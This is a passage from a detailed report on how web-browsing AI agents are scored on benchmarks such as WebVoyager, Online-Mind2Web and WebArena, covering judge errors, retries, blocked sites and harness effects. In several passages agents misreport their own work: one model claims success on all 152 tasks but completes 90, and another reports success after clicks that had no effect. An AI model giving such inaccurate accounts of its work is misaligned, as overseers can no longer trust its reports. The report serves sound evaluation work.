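| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

The percentages for missed successes are out of the runs that people counted as successes, and those for false positives are out of the runs they counted as failures. Replacing an older model with GPT-5.2 made the judges stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but missed more successes.

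False positives matter most when an agent usually fails. The published accuracy figures imply that human reviewers passed only about one in six of the Online-Mind2Web runs. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o would have passed 88% of those successes and 60% of the failures. Together, these rates give an observed success rate of about 65%, nearly four times the human figure.

It is possible to turn the formula around and estimate the true rate from an observed one:

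*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction, estimating *s* and *f* from a sample of cases that people have also labeled. The correction works poorly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With *s* at 88% and *f* at 60%, a one-point error in the observed rate moves the estimate by more than 3.5 points.

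A judge's error rates on one agent also may not apply to another. Rosset and colleagues had WebVoyager's judge assess 593 WebVoyager runs by an agent built on GPT-5, and it passed 90.6% of them. An observed rate must lie between *s* and *f*, so the judge must have recognized a larger share of successes in these runs than in Fara-7B's, where it recognized at most 88%. The Universal Verifier passed 71.0% of the same GPT-5 runs. That figure may well be too low, since the verifier missed almost a third of Fara-7B's successes, but the gap of nearly 20 points between the two judges is larger than any gap between the well-known agents of early 2025.

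### Browser Use's one-sided review

Zunic writes that "the eval model is not good" and that Browser Use therefore added an "unknown" verdict for uncertain cases. Employees then checked the runs marked "failed" or "unknown" and corrected the mistakes, but they didn't review the runs marked as successes.

An invented example shows how this affects a score. Suppose an agent attempts 600 tasks and solves 480, so its true success rate is 80%. The judge recognizes 85% of the successes and has a false-positive rate of 10%. For simplicity, the reviewers make no mistakes, and "unknown" verdicts count as failures until someone reviews them.

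| | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge alone | 408 | 12 | 420 | 70% |
| Review of "failed" and "unknown" only | 480 | 12 | 492 | 82% |
| Review of all runs | 480 | 0 | 480 | 80% |

The reviewers find all 72 missed successes among the 180 runs they check. The 12 false positives stay in the score because they are among the 420 runs the reviewers skip. In general, the one-sided review gives a score of *p* + *f*·(1 − *p*), which cannot be lower than the true rate. Akkil and colleagues also criticize the procedure for inherently favoring higher scores.

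In this example, the one-sided score is only two points too high, while the automatic score is ten points too low, so Browser Use's review may have brought its result closer to the truth. The bigger problem is that the review makes the result hard to compare with those of agents that had no such review. Under these assumptions, the same agent would get 70% if judged only by the language model, as Skyvern's was, and 82% under Browser Use's procedure. That 12-point gap is more than three times the gap between the two companies' published scores.

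The error in Browser Use's 89.1% depends on the judge's false-positive rate, which Zunic doesn't give. If that rate was 10%, the formula gives a true success rate of about 88% of the tasks counted. At the 45% that Rosset and colleagues measured on WebTailBench for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, the true success rate would be about 80%, and at the 60% from Online-Mind2Web it would be about 73%. The lower figures are probably too pessimistic, because some doubtful runs were marked "unknown" and a person looked at them. Browser Use had also changed the judge's instructions so that it read several screenshots instead of one.

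Reviewing every run would have taken much longer, but checking a sample of the automatic successes would have been enough to estimate how many were wrong. In the example, 12 of the 420 automatic successes are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three mistakes. Browser Use listed more transparency about its manual labels as future work, and it has since built a new judge.

### Successes that judges miss

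Judges can also make agents look worse than they are, especially when the judge is a rule. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on five benchmarks, and had experts label them. Only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes also passed the benchmarks' own rules. One task on WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of websites, asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent gave the right answer in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so the run was scored as a failure.

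These errors affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate of 42.3% according to the experts and 25.6% according to the rules. For the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. The Qwen agent therefore scored higher than the GPT-4o agent under the rules but nine points lower according to the experts.

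Language-model judges mostly made the opposite error from the rules: they passed runs that had failed. Lù and colleagues tested 12 of these judges, and none reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each one passed were failures. Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge with o4-mini on the same runs. Its precision was 82.0%, but it recognized only 47.8% of the successes, even fewer than the rules did.

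The more recent *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) examined 150 runs from five benchmarks, all scored as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task but the judge rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. WebArena failed one agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts about books. Another agent had to find a restaurant, but DuckDuckGo returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA.

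Two language models judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The share of wrong verdicts among those 104 ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who was judging. The 95% confidence interval for the main result is 10.4% to 22.0%. The five benchmarks mostly use rules to judge success and don't include WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web, so the result doesn't directly apply to the scores in Steel's table.

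Missed successes of this kind matter less for agents with high scores. If 10.7% of an agent's failures are really successes, a score of 60% should be about 64%, and a score of 90% should be about 91%. Raising scores this way would also repeat Browser Use's mistake, because Dong and colleagues didn't check any runs the benchmarks had scored as successes. They point out that their audit can't show how many of those were wrong.

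### Judges in 2026

Good rules can still judge success more accurately than a language model when the tester controls the software. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two on 120 computer tasks. A hard-coded checker agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a language-model judge agreed with them on 95. The checker did better because it could read the exact state of the application, while the language model had to infer part of it from what was visible. The audit by Dong and colleagues also supports this, as it found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, a benchmark whose rules check records in the business software ServiceNow.

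Testers can't look into the database of a live website, but they can record the requests the browser sends to it. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces NavEval, a judge that combines rules with a language model and uses these requests to check whether a search or filter took effect. On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval agreed with people on 97.0% of runs by three agents, SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. The test didn't include Operator or Claude Computer Use 3.7, the two agents on which WebJudge with o4-mini did worst. NavEval also can't judge runs for which the tester saved only screenshots.

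A newer model alone seems to help less. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a WebJudge-style judge using Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86.0%. WebJudge had almost the same agreement rate with o4-mini a year earlier. The Qwen judge erred mostly by being too strict, with 14 missed successes and seven false positives.

As automatic judges improve, human annotators' mistakes matter more. Rosset and colleagues had people judge Fara-7B's runs on Online-Mind2Web, then showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning and asked again. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after seeing a mistake in the verifier's explanation that they had missed. The team also rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labeled as successes, and considered eight of them failures under its own guidelines. Some of these differences come from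 stricter standards rather than annotator mistakes, and a confident explanation can also persuade a reviewer to change a correct verdict.

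## How many attempts did the agent get, and what happened when a site blocked it?

A browser agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on another, because the language model's output is partly random and live web pages change. Testers who run a task more than once have to decide which result to count. They also need a rule for runs in which the website was down or blocked the agent.

### Four things called a retry

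Developers use the word "retry" for four different procedures. Suppose the task is again to find a vegetarian lasagna for six on Allrecipes:

| Procedure | Example | Who decides to try again |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt | The agent names a lasagna for eight. The tester runs the whole task again and counts it as solved if any run succeeds. | The tester, who knows the verdict |
| Self-correction | Before answering, the agent notices the "8" and goes back to the search results. | The agent |
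| Search over branches | The agent opens several recipes, scores each page and continues from the best one. | The agent |
| Rerun after a block | Allrecipes shows an error page or a CAPTCHA, and the tester starts the task again later. | The tester, because of the website |

Giving the agent new attempts changes what the score means, because the tester uses the judge's verdict to pick out the successful run. A user has no judge and may not know which of several answers is right. Self-correction and search don't change the meaning as long as the agent chooses for itself and gives one final answer, but they make it slower and more expensive, which the success rate doesn't measure. If the tester reruns tasks after a site blocks the agent, the score measures how well the agent works when it isn't blocked.

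### From pass@1 to pass@k

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Notte's agent had a success rate of 79.0% when a language model judged its results. With that rate as *p*, the formula gives 95.6% for two attempts, 99.1% for three and 99.9996% for eight.

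Notte also reported a "task reliability" of 96.6%, meaning that its agent solved 29 of the 30 tasks at least once in eight attempts. If the formula were right, the chance of the agent failing any of the 30 tasks eight times in a row would be about one in 9,000.

The formula is too optimistic because failures cluster in the same tasks. If a task is impossible, or needs a calendar that the agent can't operate, the eighth attempt will fail like the first. Each task *i* really has its own probability *p*ᵢ, so the correct calculation is:

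pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

This can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average *p*. In the extreme case, an agent always solves 79% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@8 is also 79%.

Notte's result is much closer to the other extreme. About 50 of its roughly 240 runs failed. If Notte used the same judge for both figures, only eight of those failures were on the one unsolved task, and the rest were on tasks that the agent solved in another run. The agent solved nearly every task at least once, but a user who tried a task once would have had about a one-in-five chance of failure.

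Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge passes 10% of failed runs and its errors are independent, an impossible task has a 57% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. The real chance may be lower, because a judge that rejects a mistake once will often reject it again.

Running each task several times is good practice if the tester averages the results. The average over eight runs is still a pass@1 score, and a more precise one than a single run gives. Some makers say clearly which number they report. Magnitude, fourth in Steel's table with 93.9%, labels its score pass@1. *Surfer 2* separates the agent's 97.1% from its results "with multiple attempts".

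### Corrections within one attempt

The 97.1% still includes a good deal of checking and revision. When the agent proposes an answer, a second model, the validator, reads the task, the history of the run, the answer and the latest screenshots. *Surfer 2* explains that if the validator rejects the answer, the agent receives its feedback and continues working. The benchmark's judge plays no part in this, so the result counts as a single attempt.

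The score of Surfer-H, an older H Company agent, is harder to classify as pass@1 or pass@10. Steel lists it at 92.2% with "up to ten attempts", but the feedback between attempts came from a GPT-4o validator inside the agent. If that validator alone decided when to stop, the agent delivered one answer per task, and its score is closer to pass@1.

Self-correction can raise an agent's success rate by several percentage points. The audit by Akkil and colleagues lists Agent-E at 73.2% and a later version with automatic validation at 81.2%. In both tests, one person judged each task, the agent ran from India, and runs blocked by a site counted as failures. However, the scores come from separate papers, so the validation step may not explain the whole difference.

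Surfer 2's validator and WebVoyager's judge are both language models, and they read almost the same evidence. An agent that keeps working until one language model accepts its answer is more likely to pass another's check, even if the answer is wrong. The Agent-E scores don't have this problem, because people did the judging.

### Tree search in Project Mariner

Google published a WebVoyager score of 83.5% for Project Mariner in December 2024. Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* describes it as the result of "a single agent setup". Akkil and colleagues also list a score of 90.5% for Mariner with tree search. Steel ranks Mariner 14th using the lower score, but the higher one would put it sixth.

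In a tree search, an agent tries a few actions from the current page, scores the pages they lead to and continues from the most promising. If that route turns out badly, the agent returns to an earlier page and takes another. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested a search of this kind that visits the actual pages instead of having the model predict them. The search raised the success rate by 39.7% on VisualWebArena and 28.0% on WebArena. These are relative gains, so a 39.7% increase would turn a score of 20% into about 28%.

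Both of those benchmarks use their own copies of websites, which a tester can reset after a bad move. On a live website, an agent can leave a page of search results but can't always undo a purchase. Most WebVoyager tasks only involve finding information, so they suit tree search better than much of the work people might give an agent.

Akkil and colleagues don't say who chose between Mariner's branches, so it's unclear whether the 90.5% can be compared with pass@1 scores. If Mariner used its own scores to choose a branch, the 90.5% is a fair single-answer result from a slower agent. If the human judges counted a task as solved whenever any branch succeeded, it is a pass@k score.

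Mariner can no longer be retested. Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Google was shutting it down and moving many of its features to the Gemini API and Gemini Agent. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Project Mariner*, does not include either WebVoyager score.

### Attempts and step limits

Of the five agents companies promoted in late 2024 and early 2025, only Operator has both a stated number of attempts and a stated step limit. The table also includes two newer agents.

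| Agent | Attempts per task | Step limit | Treatment of blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One | 200 | Not stated |
| Browser Use | Not stated | Not stated | Mentions blocks, but not how they counted |
| Skyvern 2.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Browserable | None given by Steel | None given by Steel | None given by Steel |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5, tested by Kura | None given by Steel | None given by Steel | None given by Steel |
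| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google's own test | One | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B | One | 100 | None given by Steel |

OpenAI also says GPT-4o judged Operator's WebVoyager runs; the auditors had listed the judge as unknown. The Claude figure comes from Kura, so it can't show which limits Anthropic would have chosen.

Browserable had two fallback models, which Steel says were for rate limits (caps on how many requests a model provider accepts). Browserable could therefore continue in some cases where an agent with only one model would have had to wait or stop. Steel found no breakdown of how often Browserable used each model.

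A high step limit can have much the same effect as extra attempts, so two pass@1 scores can come from very different amounts of work. OpenAI let Operator take up to 200 steps, while the original WebVoyager agent had to stop after 15. Operator could therefore search, take a wrong turn and start over several times in one pass@1 run.

Browser Use's results show how much its agent relied on a higher step limit. Zunic reports averages above 15 steps on nine of the 15 websites, including 36.2 on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking.com. The agent solved 95% of the Google Flights tasks, so most of those successes must have taken more than 15 steps. Notte later capped runs at 20 steps in its own comparison of agents, which would have stopped a typical Google Flights run about halfway through.

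### When a website blocks the agent

Some websites try to detect automated visitors and then show them a CAPTCHA or refuse access. If websites block 10% of an agent's runs and the agent succeeds in 90% of the others, its reported success rate is 81% when the tester counts blocked runs as failures and 90% when the tester leaves them out.

A tester can also rerun the blocked tasks later. That gives a result close to *q* if the website lets the agent in the second time, but the tester has to decide which failures the website caused. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 80%. If the tester blames the website for a quarter of the failures and reruns those tasks, the expected score rises to 84%. If the agent actually caused those failures, the score rises only because the agent got a second attempt. The revised benchmark by Akkil and colleagues therefore allows reruns only for failures with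 a clear external cause.

Most early testers didn't say whether they counted blocked runs as failures. According to the audit, Wilbur and Agent-E counted CAPTCHAs and outages as failures, but it is unknown how every other agent on its list was scored in those cases. Wilbur's 53% and Agent-E's 73.2% are among the lowest scores on the list. Their strict rule may partly explain why they scored lower than later agents, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing how many of their runs were blocked.

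WebVoyager was meant to avoid websites with CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues found that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show CAPTCHAs intermittently or deny access. TinyFish also names Google Flights and Booking.com as sites that resist automation. These four websites account for at least 160 of the benchmark's 643 tasks, or about a quarter.

Blocks were probably less of a problem in 2024. Zunic mentions that Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, sometimes blocked Browser Use. The agent still solved 92% of the Amazon tasks and 95% of the Google Flights tasks, so few runs on those two sites can have ended in a block, unless Browser Use reran or dropped the blocked runs.

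OpenAI said at Operator's launch that the agent asks its user for help with CAPTCHAs. OpenAI instructed the model not to ask the user anything on the WebArena and OSWorld benchmarks, but on WebVoyager it gave the model only the task. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone answered when the model asked for help during the WebVoyager test, or whether such a run failed.

A blocked agent can also look for the answer elsewhere. The original WebVoyager harness sends the agent to Google after an error or a CAPTCHA, and the benchmark doesn't require the agent to stay on the first website. A block may therefore make one agent fail a task that another completes with only a few extra steps.

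### Location and type of browser

How often an agent gets blocked can depend on where its browser runs. Skyvern tested its agent in its own cloud because its customers would use it there. Skyvern argues that most other testers run the browser on their own machines, where the IP address and the fingerprint (the technical details by which a website can recognize a browser) look less suspicious to websites.

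If Skyvern is right, its 85.85% score would have been higher on a local browser, which could explain some of the gap between it and Browser Use. The argument is plausible, but Skyvern has a commercial interest in it because it sells cloud browsers. Skyvern didn't publish a local test for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. It did publish all its individual runs, so readers can look for cases where a site blocked the agent.

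The country an agent runs from also matters because, apart from the layout changes and cookie banners already described, Amazon may show its pages in another language. The auditors could establish locations only for Agent-E and for Runner H, which ran from the United States.

Testers can reduce these differences by running all the agents under the same conditions, as Browserbase did in 2025 for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents*, every model had the same timeouts and browser environment, with 75 steps per task on WebVoyager and 50 on Online-Mind2Web. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) adds that the models visited the same websites on the same day, partly to reduce differences in how often websites blocked them. Even under these conditions, a website can block one run and admit the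 next.

### Errors on purpose

To measure how errors affect an agent, a tester has to control when they happen. In *WAREX* (October 2025), Kara, Faisal and Nath did this with a program that sits between the browser and the website and can replace a page with an error message. They ran the original WebVoyager agent with GPT-4o on all 643 tasks, with a limit of 30 steps.

They tested two kinds of temporary error that a person would usually try to fix by reloading the page. For a network error, the program waited ten seconds and then showed an error page, as if the connection had failed. For a server error, it returned code 500, which means something went wrong on the website's side. In a further test, the agent's prompt included an instruction to reload the page after such errors.

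| Condition | Success rate | Average steps | Success rate with the reload instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 42% | 17.1 | Not tested |
| Network error | 2% | 24.4 | 41% |
| Server error | 30% | 19.4 | 41% |

The agent handled server errors better because its harness sent it to Google, where it could continue the task. Kara and colleagues suggest that after a network error the model treated Google as unreachable too and reported the task as infeasible. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average run became longer, so many runs must have continued without making progress.

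The agent's score fell from 42% to 2% when errors were frequent, but that result doesn't measure how often errors occur on live websites. If network errors like these affected one run in 20, the score would drop by only about two points. A CAPTCHA or a refusal of access may remain after a reload, so the recovery to 41% can't be assumed for blocked runs.

The results with the reload instruction also call for some caution. For server errors, the appendix reports a gain of 11 points on WebVoyager, but the main text reports 0.25%. The instruction helped less on the other two benchmarks, where Kara and colleagues used different agents. After network errors, it raised the success rate on WebArena from 3.7% to 7.1%, still well below the 12.4% without errors. On REAL, a benchmark with copies of popular websites, the rate fell from 4.5% to 3.6%.

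## How much of the score belongs to the harness?

Kara and colleagues found that adding one instruction to the prompt recovered nearly all the performance that the agent they tested had lost to network errors, with no change to the model. A company can also change the rest of the harness without training a new model.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair ⟨*M*, *H*⟩ of a model and a harness. The survey divides the harness into six components: what the model observes, how its context is put together, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the result. Developers can therefore gain or lose points in many parts of the harness.

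### What each part can change

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of showing hotels in Zurich for two guests from September 15 to 20. The table gives invented examples of how an agent could fail this task and how a different harness could help it succeed.

| Part of the harness | A possible failure | A change that could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Page representation | The model sees the calendar in a screenshot but clicks beside the right day | The harness also supplies the page's code, so the model can pick the day by its label |
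| Action set | The agent has to click through the calendar month by month and loses its place | The harness adds an action that enters a date directly |
| Prompts | The agent stops after choosing the dates | The prompt tells it to check every condition before it stops |
| Memory | The agent forgets that it has set the check-in date and starts again | The harness keeps a list of finished steps |
| Planner | The agent never gets to the number of guests | A planner splits the task into city, dates and guests |
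| Checker | The click on "2 guests" has no effect, but the agent reports success | A second model looks at the page and sends the agent back |
| Step limit | The agent runs out of steps on the last field | A higher limit lets it finish |

Some harnesses supply the accessibility tree instead of the full page code. Browsers produce this tree for screen readers, and it is a shorter description of the page's buttons, links and text. The original WebVoyager tests showed that text doesn't always beat images, and many harnesses now supply both.

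OpenAI's tests of Operator's model show how much help a prompt can contain. The model received only the benchmark's question on WebVoyager, but on WebArena OpenAI added tips for individual websites, such as which menu in a shop's admin pages produces sales reports and where to find an alphabetical list of forums. The prompts also specified the answer format, down to writing "5km" without a space, which matters because WebArena's rules have rejected correct answers for their wording. The model scored 58.1% on WebArena, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier web agent in OpenAI's comparison. OpenAI didn't publish a score without the tips, so it's unclear whether its model would still have come first.

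The same instruction can help one model and hurt another. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, this lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right information but declined to answer.

A larger action set can help a great deal if the website provides the tools for it. nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) compares agents that read screenshots or page structure with agents that use tools a site offers directly through WebMCP. The agents with direct tools succeeded in 97% of attempts, against 84% to 94% for the others, and cost between a third and an eleventh as much. The test covers only 49 tasks on eight sites. Lou, Peng and colleagues warn in *The Tool Illusion* that earlier studies of such tools were often small and sometimes compared agents under different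 conditions.

### Skyvern's three versions

Skyvern published WebVoyager scores for three stages of its own harness. Version 1.0 used a single prompt in a loop. When asked to put an iPhone 16, a case and a screen protector in an Amazon cart, it sometimes added three iPhones. Skyvern then added a planner, which splits the request into smaller goals and tracks which ones are finished. The agent still sometimes reported success after clicking "add to cart" with no effect, so Skyvern added a validator, which checks each goal and reports failures back to the planner.

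| Stage | Score | Share of the previous stage's failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in a loop | About 45% | |
| With a planner | About 68.7% | 43% |
| With a planner and a validator | 85.85% | 55% |

The planner and validator probably helped a lot, since differences in the task list or judge seem unlikely to explain the whole gain of about 41 points. The sequence doesn't show exactly how much each component contributed. Skyvern names the models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and describes the edited tasks only for the final test. If the earlier versions ran on other models or on the original tasks, part of the gain didn't come from the new components.

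Skyvern also added the two parts in a fixed order and reports no test of a validator without a planner. The validator may depend on the planner, because it checks the planner's goals. Each part also adds calls to a language model, so some of the gain may come from using more computation per task. Skyvern doesn't give the cost of any stage.

Adding a validator raised Agent-E's success rate by eight points, which cut its failures by about 30%, compared with 55% for Skyvern. The two agents had different kinds of judge, and a validator's effect also depends on how often the rest of the agent makes mistakes that a second check can catch.

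Kura's comparison of its agent with Claude Computer Use changed both the model and the harness. Kura describes its agent as a planner, an executor and a critic that debate every action. According to Steel, OpenAI's o1 wrote the first plan and GPT-4o filled the other roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in Anthropic's demonstration program. Adding a planner and a validator raised Skyvern's score by more than the 31 points between Kura's agent and Claude, so we can't tell from that gap whether Claude was the weaker model.

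### The same models in different harnesses

To separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's, a tester has to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Few have done so. The HAL team chose nine benchmarks for its leaderboard and found that only two had ever had four or more of its chosen models tested in the same harness. The team's own 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

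WebPageBench, published in September 2026, is the most recent test of this kind. Emelyanov and colleagues built six mock websites in Russian, including a grocery shop, a hotel site and a railway ticket office. The sites log events, such as which item an agent added to the basket and how many. A program, not a language model, judges each attempt by comparing the log with the events the task requires. The table shows the success rates on 152 tasks for the four models that ran in more than one harness.

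| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 82.2% | 59.2% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| Browser Use | 71.1% | 70.4% | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| OpenHands | 57.2% | 62.5% | 45.4% | |
| Ouroboros, fresh memory for each task | | 79.6% | | |
| Ouroboros, memory shared between tasks | | 69.7% | | |
| Ouroboros prompts on Browser Use | | | | 75.0% |
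| Screenshots only | | | | 48.0% |

OpenManus is the best harness for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna. It uses Browser Use to operate the pages but supplies its own prompts. Switching from Browser Use to OpenManus raised Gemini's success rate by 11 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 11. The two models are nearly equal in Browser Use, where they are one task apart. Gemini leads by 23 points in OpenManus, and GPT-5.6 Luna leads by five in OpenHands.

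For Qwen, the page representation seems to matter most. It scored between 73.7% and 76.3% in three harnesses that provided both page code and screenshots, but 48.0% in one that provided only screenshots. The screenshot-only harness also makes the model click by coordinates, so the drop of about 27 points reflects changes in both what the model receives and how it acts.

Unexpectedly, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about ten points higher when it started each task with an empty memory than when it could draw on earlier tasks. It also took about twice as many steps with an empty memory (27.8 against 13.1), and the whole run cost $6.69 instead of $3.91.

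In some harnesses, agents were bad at judging when they had finished a task. In OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna reported success on all 152 tasks but had completed 90. Gemini in OpenHands underreported its success, claiming 46.1% of the tasks when it had completed 57.2%. The OpenManus agent would have scored 100% under a rule like Notte's, which counted agents' own reports.

Higher costs didn't correspond to higher success rates either. Gemini's run cost $17.88 in OpenManus and $53.12 in OpenHands, where its success rate was lowest. GPT-5.6 Luna's run cost $3.23 in Browser Use and $23.19 in OpenHands.

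Each pair ran only once, so the one- and two-point differences in Qwen's column mean little. Ouroboros is the team's own harness, and its best result came with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that ran in its full version. DeepSeek received no screenshots in any harness. Mock websites don't block agents, which removes one of the harder parts of working on live sites.

### HAL's two harnesses

Princeton's HAL provides similar evidence from live websites. The team ran ten models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, on Online-Mind2Web in both the Browser-Use harness and SeeAct, an academic agent that works from screenshots. The success rates and costs in the next table come from *Online Mind2Web* and HAL's *Browser-Use* page.

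| Model | Success, Browser-Use | Success, SeeAct | Cost, Browser-Use | Cost, SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 32.0% | 42.3% | $736 | $171 |
| o3, medium | 29.0% | 39.0% | $372 | $259 |
| o4-mini, high | 20.0% | 32.0% | $298 | $229 |
| o4-mini, low | 18.3% | 31.7% | $201 | $162 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% | $237 | $271 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | $1,577 | $246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 39.3% | 36.7% | $1,610 | $326 |
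| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% | $926 | $292 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 39.3% | 30.3% | $1,152 | $368 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% | $9 | $5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models (the first four rows) all scored at least ten points higher in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, while every other model did better in Browser-Use. GPT-5 ranks first of the ten models in SeeAct but sixth in Browser-Use, behind GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode.

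Browser-Use usually cost more than SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.3 points higher with Browser-Use, but at 6.4 times the cost. HAL has double-counted some costs, but even if it doubled only the Browser-Use figure, the ratio would still be 3.2. The cost of DeepSeek V3, which ran only in Browser-Use, is even less certain. One HAL page lists $36.82 and the other $214.74, and double-counting alone can't explain the difference.

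Some of the difference in scores between harnesses may come from software faults. The HAL team found that many harnesses contain code written for particular models, and that a harness can fail without an error message, making a model look weak. GPT-5's reasoning mode didn't work at first in the software library that HAL uses to connect to models. A change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses outright. The team repaired the faults it found, but other testers may not have looked for such faults.

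HAL has paused adding new models, so its table can't show whether 2026 models depend on the harness as much as 2025 models did. In WebPageBench, at least, the choice of harness still changed the score of each of the four models by 20 points or more.

### Can the score be divided?

The HAL and WebPageBench results allow a rough answer to how much of a score belongs to the harness. For a model *m* in a harness *h*, write:

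score(*m*, *h*) = overall average + model effect + harness effect + fit

The model effect is the model's average score over all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is the harness's average score over all models minus the overall average. Fit is what remains of a model's score in a harness after subtracting the overall average and both effects, so it measures how well the model works in that particular harness. In HAL's table, the overall average is 32.8%, GPT-5's model effect is +4.4 points and SeeAct's harness effect is +0.6 points, which add up to 37.8%. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct, so the fit is +4.5 points.

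Squaring each effect and averaging the squares over the table shows how much of the variation between scores comes from each source. For WebPageBench, the calculation uses the three models that each ran in OpenManus, Browser Use and OpenHands.

| Test | Model | Harness | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, ten models in two harnesses | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| WebPageBench, three models in three harnesses | 6% | 56% | 38% |

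The harness's own share is 1% in HAL and 56% in WebPageBench. HAL used two harnesses that are about equally good on average, with models of very different strength. WebPageBench had three models of similar strength and one weak harness, OpenHands. The harness's share of a browser agent's score therefore depends on which models and harnesses a tester compares.

How well the model and harness fit together has a large effect on the score in both tests, although some of that effect is chance, since each pair ran once. A developer can't add the gain from a better model to the gain from a better harness, because the two may not work well together.

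### The WebArena survey

Guo and colleagues collected published WebArena scores and grouped them by model. Their survey covers many more harnesses than HAL or WebPageBench. Some models appear both in a simple baseline, labeled "model only", and in more elaborate systems. The baseline must still have some harness, since a model can't click on anything by itself.

| Model | Baseline | Lowest score in a named system | Highest score in a named system |
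|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.9% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.5% | 33.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 19.2% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 51.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o scored 54.6% in a system called WebOperator, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, scored 51.2% in the general-purpose harness BrowserGym. When both models ran in BrowserGym, Gemini 3 Pro led by about 20 points.

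These numbers come from separate publications, and Guo and colleagues warn that they aren't a controlled experiment. The systems differ in retries, search budgets and training data, so some of the gains may come from further training of the model. The largest jump in the survey, from 5.6% to 48.5% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, calls for particular caution for this reason. Part of GPT-4o's 41-point range may also come from answers formatted to suit WebArena's strict rules.

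More elaborate harnesses aren't necessarily better. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks in a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands. The survey's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 show larger differences between harnesses, so the small gap for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that stronger models need less help. Among 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% to 80.2%. Both benchmarks test programming, so they are only indirect evidence about browser agents.

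### What the makers disclosed

Anyone who wants to repeat a published test needs to know its harness. The table lists what the makers of the five early agents disclosed about their WebVoyager runs. The entries for Browserable come from the project's own description, *Open source browser automation library for AI agents*. The Claude row is based on Steel's notes on Kura's test.

| Agent | Model | Prompts | Code | Step limit | Trajectories |
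|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browserable | Not stated | Not stated | Agent open | Not stated | Not stated |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | Slightly changed from WebVoyager's | Agent and test code open | Not stated | Not stated |
| Skyvern 2.0 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Not stated | Agent open | Not stated | All published |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None given by Steel | Demonstration program open | None given by Steel | None given by Steel |
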